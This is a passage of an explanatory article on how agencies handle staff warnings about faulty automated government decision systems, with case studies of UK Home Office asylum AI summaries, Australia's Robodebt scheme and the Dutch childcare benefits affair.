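# Staff who report errors in automated government decision systems: how their warnings are handled and what protects them

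## Automated government decisions and the staff who see their errors

An automated decision system is software that makes or influences an official decision about a person, using fixed rules or a model trained on data. Governments use such systems to calculate tax, award benefits, allocate university places and choose whom to investigate, and some now use them to summarise the papers in a case. Sometimes the result takes effect with no official involved, and sometimes an official sees the result and makes the decision.

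People affected by automated decisions seldom know enough to object to the software itself. France's public ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, gets few complaints about it. Its *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) explains that complainants dispute the outcome because they cannot see the automated part of the process. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes a British minister acknowledging that officials do not specifically tell asylum seekers when AI has been used in handling their claim.

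Caseworkers, lawyers, data scientists, auditors and other staff whose work lets them see and judge a system's outputs are all analysts in a broad sense. They are often the first to notice an anomaly, meaning an output or pattern of outputs that they have reason to think is wrong, unlawful or unexplained. Whether an agency corrects an error early depends a good deal on how it treats their warnings.

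### Three kinds of system

Fixed-rule systems are the oldest kind of automated decision system. A programmer writes out every step, and the software applies the steps to data specified in advance. The French tax administration has calculated income tax this way for decades. If the programmer has misread the statute, the result is wrong in the same way for everyone the rule applies to, and a person can prove the error by comparing the rule with the statute.

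To build a learned risk score, developers give a program records of past cases and tell it what result to predict, and the program derives its own method of predicting that result from the records. The agency then ranks new cases by score and sends officials to check the highest. The Defender of Rights lists the targeting of tax-fraud checks among the French systems that predict a risk by analysing data, but the list sorts systems by use, so it does not establish how much of the targeting is machine-learned. A score does not by itself take money from anyone, but it determines who has to answer questions, and officials cannot check it against a written rule because there is none.

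Generative tools draft or summarise text. In April 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced one to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses GPT-4o, a large language model from the American company OpenAI, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The AI writes the whole summary but has no formal part in the decision. A Home Office spokesperson told the magazine WIRED that trained caseworkers decide claims and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The main risk is that a summary reads well but omits the fact that should decide the claim. In a 2024 pilot, technical specialists read every summary before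 caseworkers used it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

An agency can combine these, using a learned score to pick the file, a fixed rule to calculate the debt and a generative tool to draft the letter. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs. That definition fits a risk score or a text generator far better than a tax calculator.

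### Who can see what

Automated decisions can go wrong at several points, and the errors staff are able to notice depend on their jobs. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations to the US government, lists several sources of error. Developers may train a system on inaccurate or irrelevant data. The software may misstate the law. A person's record may be wrong, or an official may misread an unclear recommendation. A probabilistic tool also produces some wrong results even when everyone does their job properly. Caseworkers are well placed to catch a wrong record but badly placed to catch bad training data, and the reverse is true of data scientists.

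The table below shows roughly who usually sees what in a large agency. The data protection officer is an official whom European and British law requires public bodies to appoint to monitor their use of personal data.

| Role | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | One person's file, the system's output on it, the person's reply | Files on other desks; the rule or model behind the output |
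| Compliance officer | Samples of finished cases, set against procedure | Cases outside the sample; faults for which the checklist has no box |
| Data scientist | Outputs and error rates across the caseload, often the training data | The papers and conversations behind a single record |
| Lawyer | Whether the rule, and the use made of it, has a basis in law | How the software applies the rule, unless someone brings examples |
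| Data protection officer | Which personal data the system uses, and why | Daily outputs; changes since the last assessment |
| Internal auditor | Records and controls across several units | Whatever nobody wrote down; faults that need specialist skill to find |
| Supplier's engineer | Code, settings, logs and test results | What later happened to the person |

In a British Home Office pilot, asylum caseworkers received summaries that didn't refer to the transcript, because the designers had left references out to keep the trial technically simple. Of the 26 users who answered the survey, about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Illingworth points out that nobody can see an omission without already knowing what should be there. The Home Office requires caseworkers to read all the evidence, but the tool saved 23 minutes a case by reducing the time they spent reviewing transcripts,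 and Illingworth argues that it saves this time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. But users told the Home Office that the summary worked as a refresher, which may explain some of the saving.

After the rollout, caseworkers reported far fewer bad summaries than specialists found. Caseworkers report errors to an inbox. In a written answer to parliament, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a minister said staff already had a dedicated address for reporting errors in a companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises information on claimants' home countries. The department was setting out the same approach for the summaries. According to Illingworth's account of the department's disclosures, the inbox received seven reports in four months. Specialists who sampled 203 summaries failed 45 (22%). They fail a summary if it is no use for getting oriented in the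 case or if it scores badly on factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers missing key facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary.

Specialists found 45 failures in a small sample, while the whole workforce sent in seven reports. Caseworkers may have missed the faults, noticed them and worked from the transcript instead, or seen no point in reporting them, and the totals don't show which. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts the specialists' sample at about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, with the case count standing in for the undisclosed number of summaries.

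Aggregate data are useful only if someone examines them. In another answer the same day, also published as the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), the minister said that the department logs every question caseworkers put to the policy search tool and can audit the logs. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that specialist testing of the tool had stopped by August 2026.

Appeals are another source of aggregate evidence. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor them, since a high rate of challenges may point to a flaw in the system. After the Home Office changed its casework software, it could not give decision-making units data on the outcomes of appeals against their decisions, which made it harder for staff to spot trends, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). The inspection mostly concerned decisions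 that people made without AI. Of 252 decision makers who answered a survey question in July 2025, six had used the summary tool and 95 had used the policy search tool. Departing decision makers typically left after about 11 months, which gave them little time to learn what a normal caseload looks like.

Automation also changes which of these roles exist. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) draws on an older prediction that staff would divide into people who design the system, people who manage the process, and "interfaces" such as help desks and complaints lawyers, who deal with the public. People in the last group hear about the errors but take no part in designing the system. When Michigan introduced MiDAS, an automated system for detecting unemployment fraud that Giest and Klievink class as AI, the state let go roughly a third of the agency staff who dealt directly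 with citizens. After criticism, it had to create new posts to oversee the system and its data.

### Odd cases and patterns

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 10,000 people and uses a risk score learned from past cases to pick 500 of them each month for a fraud check. Fifty caseworkers check ten files each. In the past cases, fraudulent claims often had one name on the claim and another on the bank account, so a mismatch raises the score. Four hundred of the 10,000 people have two surnames, and some banks drop the second. The score flags 100 of these 400 people.

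Each caseworker therefore sees about two such people a month. She opens the file, notices the missing surname, clears the claim and moves on. Two false alarms in ten look like routine errors. She never handles the files that weren't flagged, so she can't tell whether people with two surnames make up 20% of all claimants or 4%.

A data scientist with the full table can see that the score selects people with two surnames more often. It selected 100 of the 400 people with two surnames, or 25%, and 400 of the other 9,600, or about 4%. At the lower rate, it would have selected about 17 of the 400. But the data scientist can't tell the cause from the table. The numbers would be the same if people with two surnames committed more fraud, and a manager who trusts the score may well give that explanation. Finding the actual cause requires someone to collect the files that caseworkers cleared and forgot.

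A similar gap remains in the asylum pilot. Specialists rejected 9% of summaries, but Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes that it is unknown how those errors vary by nationality, language or case complexity. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test fully for differences in outcome between groups.

### Warnings and what can follow them

An analyst with a doubt ordinarily gives an internal warning, which is a report to a manager, a lawyer or an official channel inside the organisation. The Home Office inbox is one such channel. The sender only has to describe the fault, and the email need not have any legal standing.

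A protected disclosure is a report that meets conditions set by statute, so it is unlawful to punish the author for it. The conditions vary by country and usually concern the subject of the report, who receives it and what the author believed. An email to a line manager can be both an internal warning and a protected disclosure, and the author may find out whether it was protected only when a tribunal rules on it.

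Some information leaves the organisation and reaches the press or parliament. The Week's *The UK’s AI experiment on children seeking asylum* describes a leaked report on facial age estimation, a machine-learned system that immigration officers are to use from 2027 to help judge whether a migrant is a child. The report, which the Home Office had tried to withhold, found the technology least accurate for migrants from countries such as Eritrea and Sudan. Members of parliament can also get ministers to answer questions on the record. Two members working with Open Rights Group submitted eleven written questions about the asylum tools, but the group's listed sources are ministers' replies and responses to freedom of information requests, not disclosures by staff.

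How a warning is handled is a separate question from how the person who gave it is treated. Sidelining means reducing a person's influence without dismissing them, for example by reassigning them, leaving them out of meetings or checking their work more closely. Reprisal is harm done to an employee because of a report, and whether a given act counts as reprisal is a legal question. A transfer to another team may be reprisal or part of a reorganisation that was already planned, and the two can look identical from outside.

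Managers can also ignore a warning without retaliating against the person who raised it. Asylum staff frequently told the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's team that managers "dismissed or ignored" their concerns. Those concerns were about stress and rising targets, not AI, and the inspectors found it hard to establish exactly how managers had handled them.

### Limits of the evidence

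Most detailed accounts of such warnings come from inquiries into failures, which can often compel witnesses and documents that would otherwise stay in the files. A warning that a manager acted on tends to leave little record beyond a corrected setting and a closed email thread. In a rare published example of checking that worked, specialists removed 9% of the summaries from the asylum pilot, and the affected cases went ahead in the usual way. The inspectors of asylum casework gave only a few lines to staff who had improperly used ChatGPT and Copilot in decision letters and interviews, a problem that managers said they had dealt with. Known cases can therefore show how a warning fails, but not what share of warnings fail. The fuller record on the British asylum tools is slanted in a different way, since much of it comes from a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend them.

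Few of the systems in the best-documented cases used machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts with a fixed averaging rule, and in the Dutch childcare benefits affair officials made many of the harmful decisions manually. An official who doubted an averaging rule could do the calculation on paper and show a manager the result, but a caseworker who doubts a machine-learned score cannot check it this way.

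## How warnings about Australia's Robodebt scheme were softened and set aside

Under the Robodebt programme, the Australian government demanded repayment from welfare recipients whose tax records seemed to show more income than they had reported. Officials piloted the programme in 2015 and put it fully online in September 2016. The government abandoned its central method in November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

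The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, designed and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Staff in both departments gave internal warnings, and the record of what happened to those warnings is unusually full. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. The inquiry heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the report's preface and overview.

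The scheme's software compared two numbers and, if they differed, applied a fixed rule. No part of the scheme used AI, and in 2015 staff did much of the work manually, using the same tax data.

### Income averaging

Australian law based a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight. Employers, however, gave the tax office a total for a period of employment, and they could give that period simply as the financial year. Robodebt divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

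Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she has no income. She reports all this correctly, but her employer gives the tax office only the annual total.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

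The size of her debt depends on the income test. In 2012–13, one of the first three years that Robodebt covered, a person on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, could have A$62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The payment then fell by 50 cents for each dollar between A$62 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. Leaving aside small concessions for people who find work, an income of A$1,000 reduces the payment by:

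0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 250) = 94 + 450 = A$544

A single adult without children received about A$490 a fortnight, which is less than the reduction. On the averaged figures, the woman was entitled to nothing and had to repay all 13 fortnights of payments, about A$6,370, although she actually owed nothing. A 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, could add another A$637. If she had earned half as much, the same calculation would have produced a false debt of A$244 a fortnight, or A$3,172.

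Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but not for those who have casual or seasonal jobs or move between work and benefits. Many welfare recipients are in one of these groups.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Australian welfare agencies had averaged income for more than 30 years. Experienced officers first asked the recipient and the employer for details and averaged only when they could not establish the fortnightly figures, and few people complained. Robodebt instead applied averaging automatically unless the recipient supplied evidence against it, sometimes about a job held five years earlier.

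Many recipients never had a real chance to do that. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people responded when the department wrote to them. Some had moved house. Others later logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, but the system did not warn them that it would use their answer to average their income.

### Legal doubts in 2014

For the 2013–14 tax year, Human Services received mismatches for about 260,000 people but had staff to review only about 30,000. Jason Ryman, a director in its compliance branch, led work on a cheaper method from early 2014. In a minute that June, he wrote that legislation did not prevent averaging and that only departmental policy limited it to a last resort. He proposed seeking advice on this and using the government's deregulation programme to change the policy.

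The department's own lawyers gave feedback in July. The National Anti-Corruption Commission recounts that a deputy general counsel was concerned about the accuracy of the debts if letters quoted specific amounts, and that the lawyers' solution was to reword the letters to mention a possible debt without a figure. Ryman objected in an email that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

Tenille Collins, an assistant director on the project, later told the Royal Commission that staff had discussed the risk of inaccurate debts with the lawyers many times. She said the consensus was that the risk already existed and that internal reviews and appeals dealt with it effectively. This was a poor description of the new process, because a person who never saw the letter could not appeal, though it may have been a fair description of the old one, in which an officer had investigated each case before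 averaging.

Scott Britton, a Human Services manager, noted on Ryman's June minute that he had already raised the idea with Social Services and that two branch managers there were interested. Officials from the two departments met to discuss it on 14 October 2014. They included Cameron Brown, the Social Services director for payment integrity and debt management, and Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager responsible for payment integrity. On 22 October the heads of the two departments signed an agreement to share information and solve problems cooperatively. Five days later Britton emailed Social Services an analysis of the tax data. Within five minutes Withnell complained to him, "now we have given away control of it!" Britton withdrew the email, though he replied that Withnell had agreed to send the data.

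Information Age's *Public servants knew robodebt was dodgy* reports that Social Services meanwhile asked its in-house lawyers whether the method was legally defensible. In late 2014 the lawyers replied that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff were blunter. David Mason, acting director for rates and means testing, wrote in November that his side would not support the proposal. He called it flawed because the calculation "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

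The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, the magazine of the New South Wales Law Society. Brown, who had been at the October meeting, left his post on 23 November. So Human Services was building the scheme on its own compliance branch's reading of the statute, while the department responsible for the statute held written advice that cast doubt on that reading.

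Human Services also had a warning from its own trial calculation on cases from 2010–11. Averaging produced a debt in 94% of them, and a project officer, Bianca Norris, sent Collins the results on 27 November. The trial could not separate real debts from false ones, which would have required payslips for a sample of the cases. The 94% figure did not prove the method wrong, because the department was testing cases where the records already disagreed. Collins had reservations about the proposal. According to The Mandarin, Ryman shared them but felt time pressure to push it forward.

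### From the ministers' brief to Cabinet

Social Services staff sent their objection to Human Services in January 2015, but there is no evidence that they included the legal advice. Murray Kimber, a branch manager, said that using the tax data in this way would require a change in the law. Andrew Whitecross, then an acting group manager, told Human Services by email that his department did not support the proposal because it was probably unlawful. On 16 January officials briefed the human services minister, Marise Payne, on the possible need for legislation.

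Kimber also drafted wording for the brief to ministers, and officials later edited it down. The brief, called an Executive Minute, went to Payne and to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, on 12 February. In it, Human Services officers still warned that Social Services had advised that the law would have to change and that policy might have to. According to a summary in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, they also acknowledged in the brief that officials could not rely on the tax data for accurate fortnightly figures.

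But the warning had become weaker by the time it reached ministers. Whitecross had told Human Services that his department opposed the plan, whereas ministers read that it needed some legislation, alongside an estimate that it would save A$1.2 billion. On 20 February, Morrison signed the minute, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

By 3 March, eleven days later, officials had prepared a proposal for Cabinet that dropped the warning, mentioned no legal risk and said the scheme needed no legislation. It also left out averaging and stated, falsely, that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Yet it kept the same 866,857 reviews and nearly the same savings, A$1.1 billion. In the overview that Tasmanian Times reprinted, Holmes calls it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped. She also points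 out that the alternative, legislation, would have required Parliament to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years before, and that the government could expect opposition inside and outside Parliament.

A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. Ministers who had not seen the February brief were given nothing that suggested a legal problem.

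Officials explained the omission in different ways. Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (most senior official) of Human Services, said she "did not notice" the change and that ministers had not pressured her (*Top bureaucrat Kathryn Campbell 'did not notice' major robodebt change*, The New Daily, 2023). She also testified that she thought at the time that the scheme was legal (Johnson, *'I thought fairness had been achieved'*, 2023). Morrison said officials had told him that the department had an established practice of averaging tax data when a recipient did not respond. The Royal Commission rejected his evidence as untrue.

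The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell, a senior official, intentionally misled Social Services officers while his department and theirs were preparing the Cabinet submission. He had told its investigators that he always knew the proposal involved averaging. On that finding, he deceived Social Services staff about the plan they had objected to, and the objectors did not simply give up their position.

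The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changing the budget rules so that every new proposal states whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully. Any legal advice on that question should be attached when the proposal goes to other agencies and Cabinet ministers. The second requirement is stronger because the 2015 proposal contained a false statement about legislation, which a minister could have checked against the Social Services advice had it been attached.

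### Reports from compliance staff

Under the old process, a compliance officer handling a mismatch read the file, phoned the recipient and, if that didn't resolve it, required the employer to supply pay details. Those steps would have cleared the woman in the example. Robodebt was meant to save money by removing them. Human Services left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told officers to direct recipients to the website.

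That kept staff from having the conversations that would have shown them a debt was wrong. Jenny Miller went to a Centrelink office in Melbourne in 2016 with her son, Rhys Cauzzo, who had received debt notices for A$28,000. She says in Now To Love's *A fraudulent $28,000 debt cost Jenny's son his life* that staff had been instructed not to discuss debt notices and would not explain the calculation. Cauzzo took his own life in January 2017.

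Compliance officers still saw errors. The system sometimes deleted income that a person had declared. It could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. It also mishandled particular allowances. The department had fully launched the online system without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual programme, and had not planned to test the screens with users until 2017, after the launch.

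Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, reported such flaws in detail. According to The Canberra Times, she warned that the government was "stealing" from the most vulnerable. Her reports went as high as Campbell, who had direct access to the minister, and the replies restated the department's policy. Taylor retired in mid-2017 without her warnings having been heeded.

She was describing what the software did to individual files, so restating the policy could not resolve her concern. A manager would have had to check some of the files against payslips, which was the work the scheme was meant to avoid. Staff also disputed in writing what managers were telling them. Exhibits published by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme include a proposed reply to an update from the national manager and an email headed "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary", which refers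 to a message of 25 January 2017.

By then newspapers were reporting many complaints about wrong debts. Human Services paused the online system that month and worked on the problems recipients had using it. When the system resumed, it still averaged income. Better screens could help people enter their old payslips if they had them, but people who did not respond still got a debt based on the average.

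The Royal Commission recommended that the agency, now called Services Australia, consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and that managers have a constructive process for reviewing and responding to feedback. It also recommended that senior executives spend time serving the public. These recommendations do not give an officer in Taylor's position a way to force an answer.

The tax office had collected the income data to assess annual tax, which hardly depends on the fortnight in which someone earned the money. The Royal Commission told the tax office and Human Services to review their joint data-matching immediately, document every step and make sure their protocols complied with the law. It also recommended that the government get legal advice on whether the whole data exchange was lawful. These legal questions were still unresolved in 2023, more than three years after the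 scheme ended.

### What the lawyers wrote and left unfinished

In January 2017, lawyers at Human Services were preparing advice on averaging. Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel, met a colleague, Lisa Carmody, on 10 January to discuss its progress and told her that the argument for averaging was weak. Gladman described the meeting in an email that the Royal Commission displayed, as reported in InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). He wrote that he "believed" the meeting took place on the morning of 10 January, so the email seems to be a later recollection.

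He does not seem to have shared his doubt outside the legal division. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told officers that month to stop work on a request for legal advice, so that the Ombudsman would not learn that the scheme was unlawful. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about government and was examining Robodebt at the time. The commission also found that the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, dishonestly refrained from advising senior executives in 2017 that averaging was unlawful, because she expected that they did not want to hear it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined both women's conduct and concluded that neither had acted corruptly as its statute defines corruption.

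Musolino told the inquiry that officials had discussed getting outside legal advice but decided against it because other reviews were already under way and the department was struggling to manage those and the media attention, according to Public Spectrum's *Robodebt scheme not reviewed due to ‘stretched resources’*. The pressure was real, but this was a weak reason not to get advice. The Ombudsman, one of the reviewers she mentioned, was asking the departments for their legal advice, so each side was partly relying on the other to settle whether the scheme was lawful.

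The department also hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help with the scheme's operation. PwC substantially completed a report, but the department never received it and still paid the balance of the contract. According to the Royal Commission, Campbell had told a PwC employee not to provide the report in writing. Anti-corruption investigators later obtained eight documents from PwC, but none recorded such an instruction or a decision by the department to do without the final report.

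Social Services still had the 2014 advice on file. In 2017, after the Ombudsman had begun to investigate, the department obtained a second opinion from its own lawyers. The Royal Commission later found that the new advice was incorrect and that someone had put pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. Once they had the new advice, officials gave it to the Ombudsman in one document with the old advice, and said that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. They withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was the same.

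In 2014 Social Services sought advice on whether averaging was defensible. By September 2017 its legal team was seeking advice to justify averaging while others were questioning its lawfulness, according to Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. A lawyer asked to justify a practice can set out the best available argument without saying how strong it is. Gladman had accepted that there was an argument for averaging but thought it was weak.

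Leaving advice in draft has a similar effect, because officials can treat a draft as if the question were still open. The Royal Commission wanted both departments to finalise any draft advice within three months or record a decision not to, with reasons. It also wanted their agreement to require them to share legal advice wherever their work overlaps. If a refusal to finish an opinion were recorded, later readers could at least see who had made the decision.

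Renee Leon, who succeeded Campbell as secretary of Human Services, raised the lawfulness of the scheme with Musolino in 2018. The Royal Commission found that Musolino overstated the case for averaging in her reply and cited a principle of law that she knew did not exist. The anti-corruption investigators again made no finding of corrupt conduct. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Staff lawyers at Social Services had raised the same problem almost five years earlier.

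### Consequences for the officials

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, made the first formal findings against individuals after the inquiry. In September 2024 it found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, as reported in The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024). The Commission named Campbell and Leon. Its taskforce attributed the failures partly to officials who lost their objectivity while pursuing a government priority.

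Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. Six of those people were referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Withnell, Campbell, Musolino, Morrison, and two senior Social Services officials, Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert. In April 2024 the commission decided to take no action on any of them. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner, Paul Brereton, had mishandled a conflict of interest. According to Head Topics' *Paul Brereton’s Combative Defence Amid Ongoing NACC Investigation*, the conflict concerned Campbell, to whom he was connected through the army reserve. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner.

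She heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days. Her report, published in March 2026, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled Social Services officers in 2015, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Wilson had left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response to the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

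The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It makes its findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation are also not admissible in criminal proceedings. In Withnell's case, that left a reasonable doubt about the extent of his involvement and his state of mind.

Both officials were found corrupt for lying to, or trying to mislead, another part of government, not for ignoring a warning. An official who reads a subordinate's objection and only sends back a paragraph of policy may breach the code of conduct, but these findings give little reason to think that doing so would count as corruption.

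Critics objected to the secrecy as well as the result. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* argued that the deputy commissioner had set the legal test for public hearings higher than the statute required. On the day of the report, independent MP Kate Chaney called for the release of the sealed chapter and for a law governing automated decisions in the public service (Chaney 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*). The chapter has since come out, and every investigation it recommended has finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

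As of late 2026, nobody has faced criminal charges over the scheme. The government has refunded nearly 500,000 people and is preparing legislation to exempt compensation for about 125,000 of those affected from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

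## How a legal warning was lost in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the Dutch tax administration, pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. During the 2010s it stopped benefits for many parents on suspicion of fraud and demanded repayment, often of sums they could not afford. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The inquiry heard its witnesses under oath, according to its letter presenting the report to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Parlementaire Ondervragingscommissie*, 2020).

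Much of the damage came from a strict reading of the law, under which the branch could set a parent's benefit for the whole year at zero if she had paid only part of her own share of the childcare costs. The Finance Ministry described this reading to parliament in late 2022 in *Herziene antwoorden op de op 21 oktober jl. gestelde vragen*, a set of revised answers about the affair.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of what a parent pays. She receives €9,000 and should add €1,000, but adds only €900. Under the strict reading she would have to repay all €9,000, while under a proportional reading she would repay €90. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, often ruled for the branch in such cases and did not change its position until October 2019.

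An algorithm did play a part in the affair, but the best-known internal warning was about something else.

### The risk model and the CAF-11 investigation

The branch handled most applications automatically. Staff followed a strict decision tree, and the law left them little discretion. The branch also used a learned risk score, its risk classification model, to choose which applications staff would examine. The privacy regulator concluded in July 2020 that the model's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

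In 2013, after a public outcry over benefit fraud, the tax administration set up a team called CAF to look for abuse organised by intermediaries such as tax advisers and childminding agencies. Its eleventh case, known as CAF-11 Hawaï, concerned one childminding agency. The team acted on inspection reports from the municipal health service, and the benefits branch then stopped payments to the agency's customers and examined their claims by hand. The National Ombudsman later counted 232 affected families.

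| | Risk classification model | CAF-11 Hawaï |
|---|---|---|
| Who came under scrutiny | Applicants with high scores | Parents who used one childminding agency |
| What set off the check | A score from a self-learning model | Reports from the municipal health service |
| Who judged the claim | Staff, after the model had selected it | Staff, by hand |
| Main faults | Discriminatory use of nationality | Payments stopped on the wrong legal basis; objections left unanswered for two years |
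| Documented warning | A tip to the privacy regulator, April 2017 | Sandra Palmen's memo, March 2017 |

Both involved nationality. For CAF cases, an employee ran a database query that returned parents' first and second nationalities, among other details. Menno Snel, the responsible state secretary (a junior minister), told parliament in June 2019 that nationality had never been a criterion for opening a case, because cases always started from outside reports. The regulator nevertheless found that the branch had also discriminated by using nationality to detect organised fraud.

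Palmen's memo had five headings, covering a court ruling, objections and appeals, and three complaint procedures. Palmen was warning about how officials had treated the parents in CAF-11, not about the model.

There is little evidence that staff questioned the model internally. The closest is a tip that the privacy regulator received in April 2017, described in PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), a reconstruction that the Finance Ministry commissioned. The informant reported that the branch kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants in Excel files, and suspected that it used nationality to select people for checks. The informant may well have worked there, since they knew about the spreadsheets, but PwC does not identify them as staff. In July 2017 the branch told the regulator that it had no data on second nationalities, which was untrue. The regulator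 published its findings three years later.

### What Palmen wrote

Palmen became the branch's first coordinator for professional and legal standards in September 2016. She came from the older, tax-collecting side of the organisation, where such coordinators were normal. In December a manager asked her to look at how the branch was coordinating its work on CAF-11, partly because the National Ombudsman had begun an investigation.

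On 8 March 2017 the branch lost an appeal in the Council of State. The judges confirmed that one of the CAF-11 parents was entitled to €7,112 for January to August 2014, and criticised the branch for stopping her advance without due care and against the rules on suspension. The court had previously held that a parent who left part of her own share of the childcare costs unpaid lost her entitlement for the whole year, but in this case it considered the months before and after the branch stopped the advance separately.

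Palmen finished her advice two days later. She still thought the case against the childminding agency was strong, but she wrote that the branch had undermined it by using the wrong legal basis to stop payments and by breaching several principles of law. She asked the managers how anyone could have opened an investigation without work instructions, stopped the benefits of 300 people in this way and left objections unanswered for two years. In her view, the branch had acted culpably. She advised it to uphold the parents' complaints and offer them a settlement, with compensation in exchange for giving up further appeals. She predicted heavy criticism from the Ombudsman and warned that the matter would reach the state secretary if managers did not accept the Ombudsman's recommendations.

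Palmen's internal warning was unusually complete, with a legal analysis, a remedy and a forecast. The Ombudsman's report that August was critical, as Palmen had predicted. But Palmen understated one part of the problem. A team leader who reviewed the file in 2019 found that the original investigation of the agency was itself unsound, and that the records were too scattered and incomplete to justify what the branch had done to the parents.

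### The replaced sentence

Palmen emailed the memo to her manager at 10:01 on 13 March and asked whether it was suitable for the management team. The manager forwarded it to a colleague on that team, who replied that evening, shocked at the effects of "our uncoordinated actions". The colleague wanted the director to see the memo as soon as possible and also asked for one change.

Palmen had written that she unfortunately played no part in the decision to appeal and "would have advised against this". Her manager replaced the passage with a statement that a different choice "could/should have been made" and that it would have prevented the present consequences. The director received the new version at 20:32.

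The edit removed a named specialist's objection and any hint that the managers had gone ahead without consulting a specialist, but it kept all of the legal criticism and the word "culpably". The colleague had proposed only "could", and the manager changed this to "could/should", which conceded more than the edit required. The original wording also had a weakness, because the branch may have decided to appeal before it had a coordinator to consult. The lower court had ruled in November 2015, ten months before Palmen's appointment.

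The change had a small effect in 2022, when members of parliament asked whether continuing the litigation had been in line with Palmen's advice. The ministry quoted the replacement sentence and inferred from it that she had disagreed, although her own words would have answered the question directly.

### The away day and what followed

The management team discussed the memo on 14 March at an away day, an informal meeting without a fixed agenda. The people PwC interviewed remembered a short discussion, mainly about what to do next. The minutes record the lost court case, several phone calls from the parents' lawyer that day and the Ombudsman's inquiry, but do not mention a memo.

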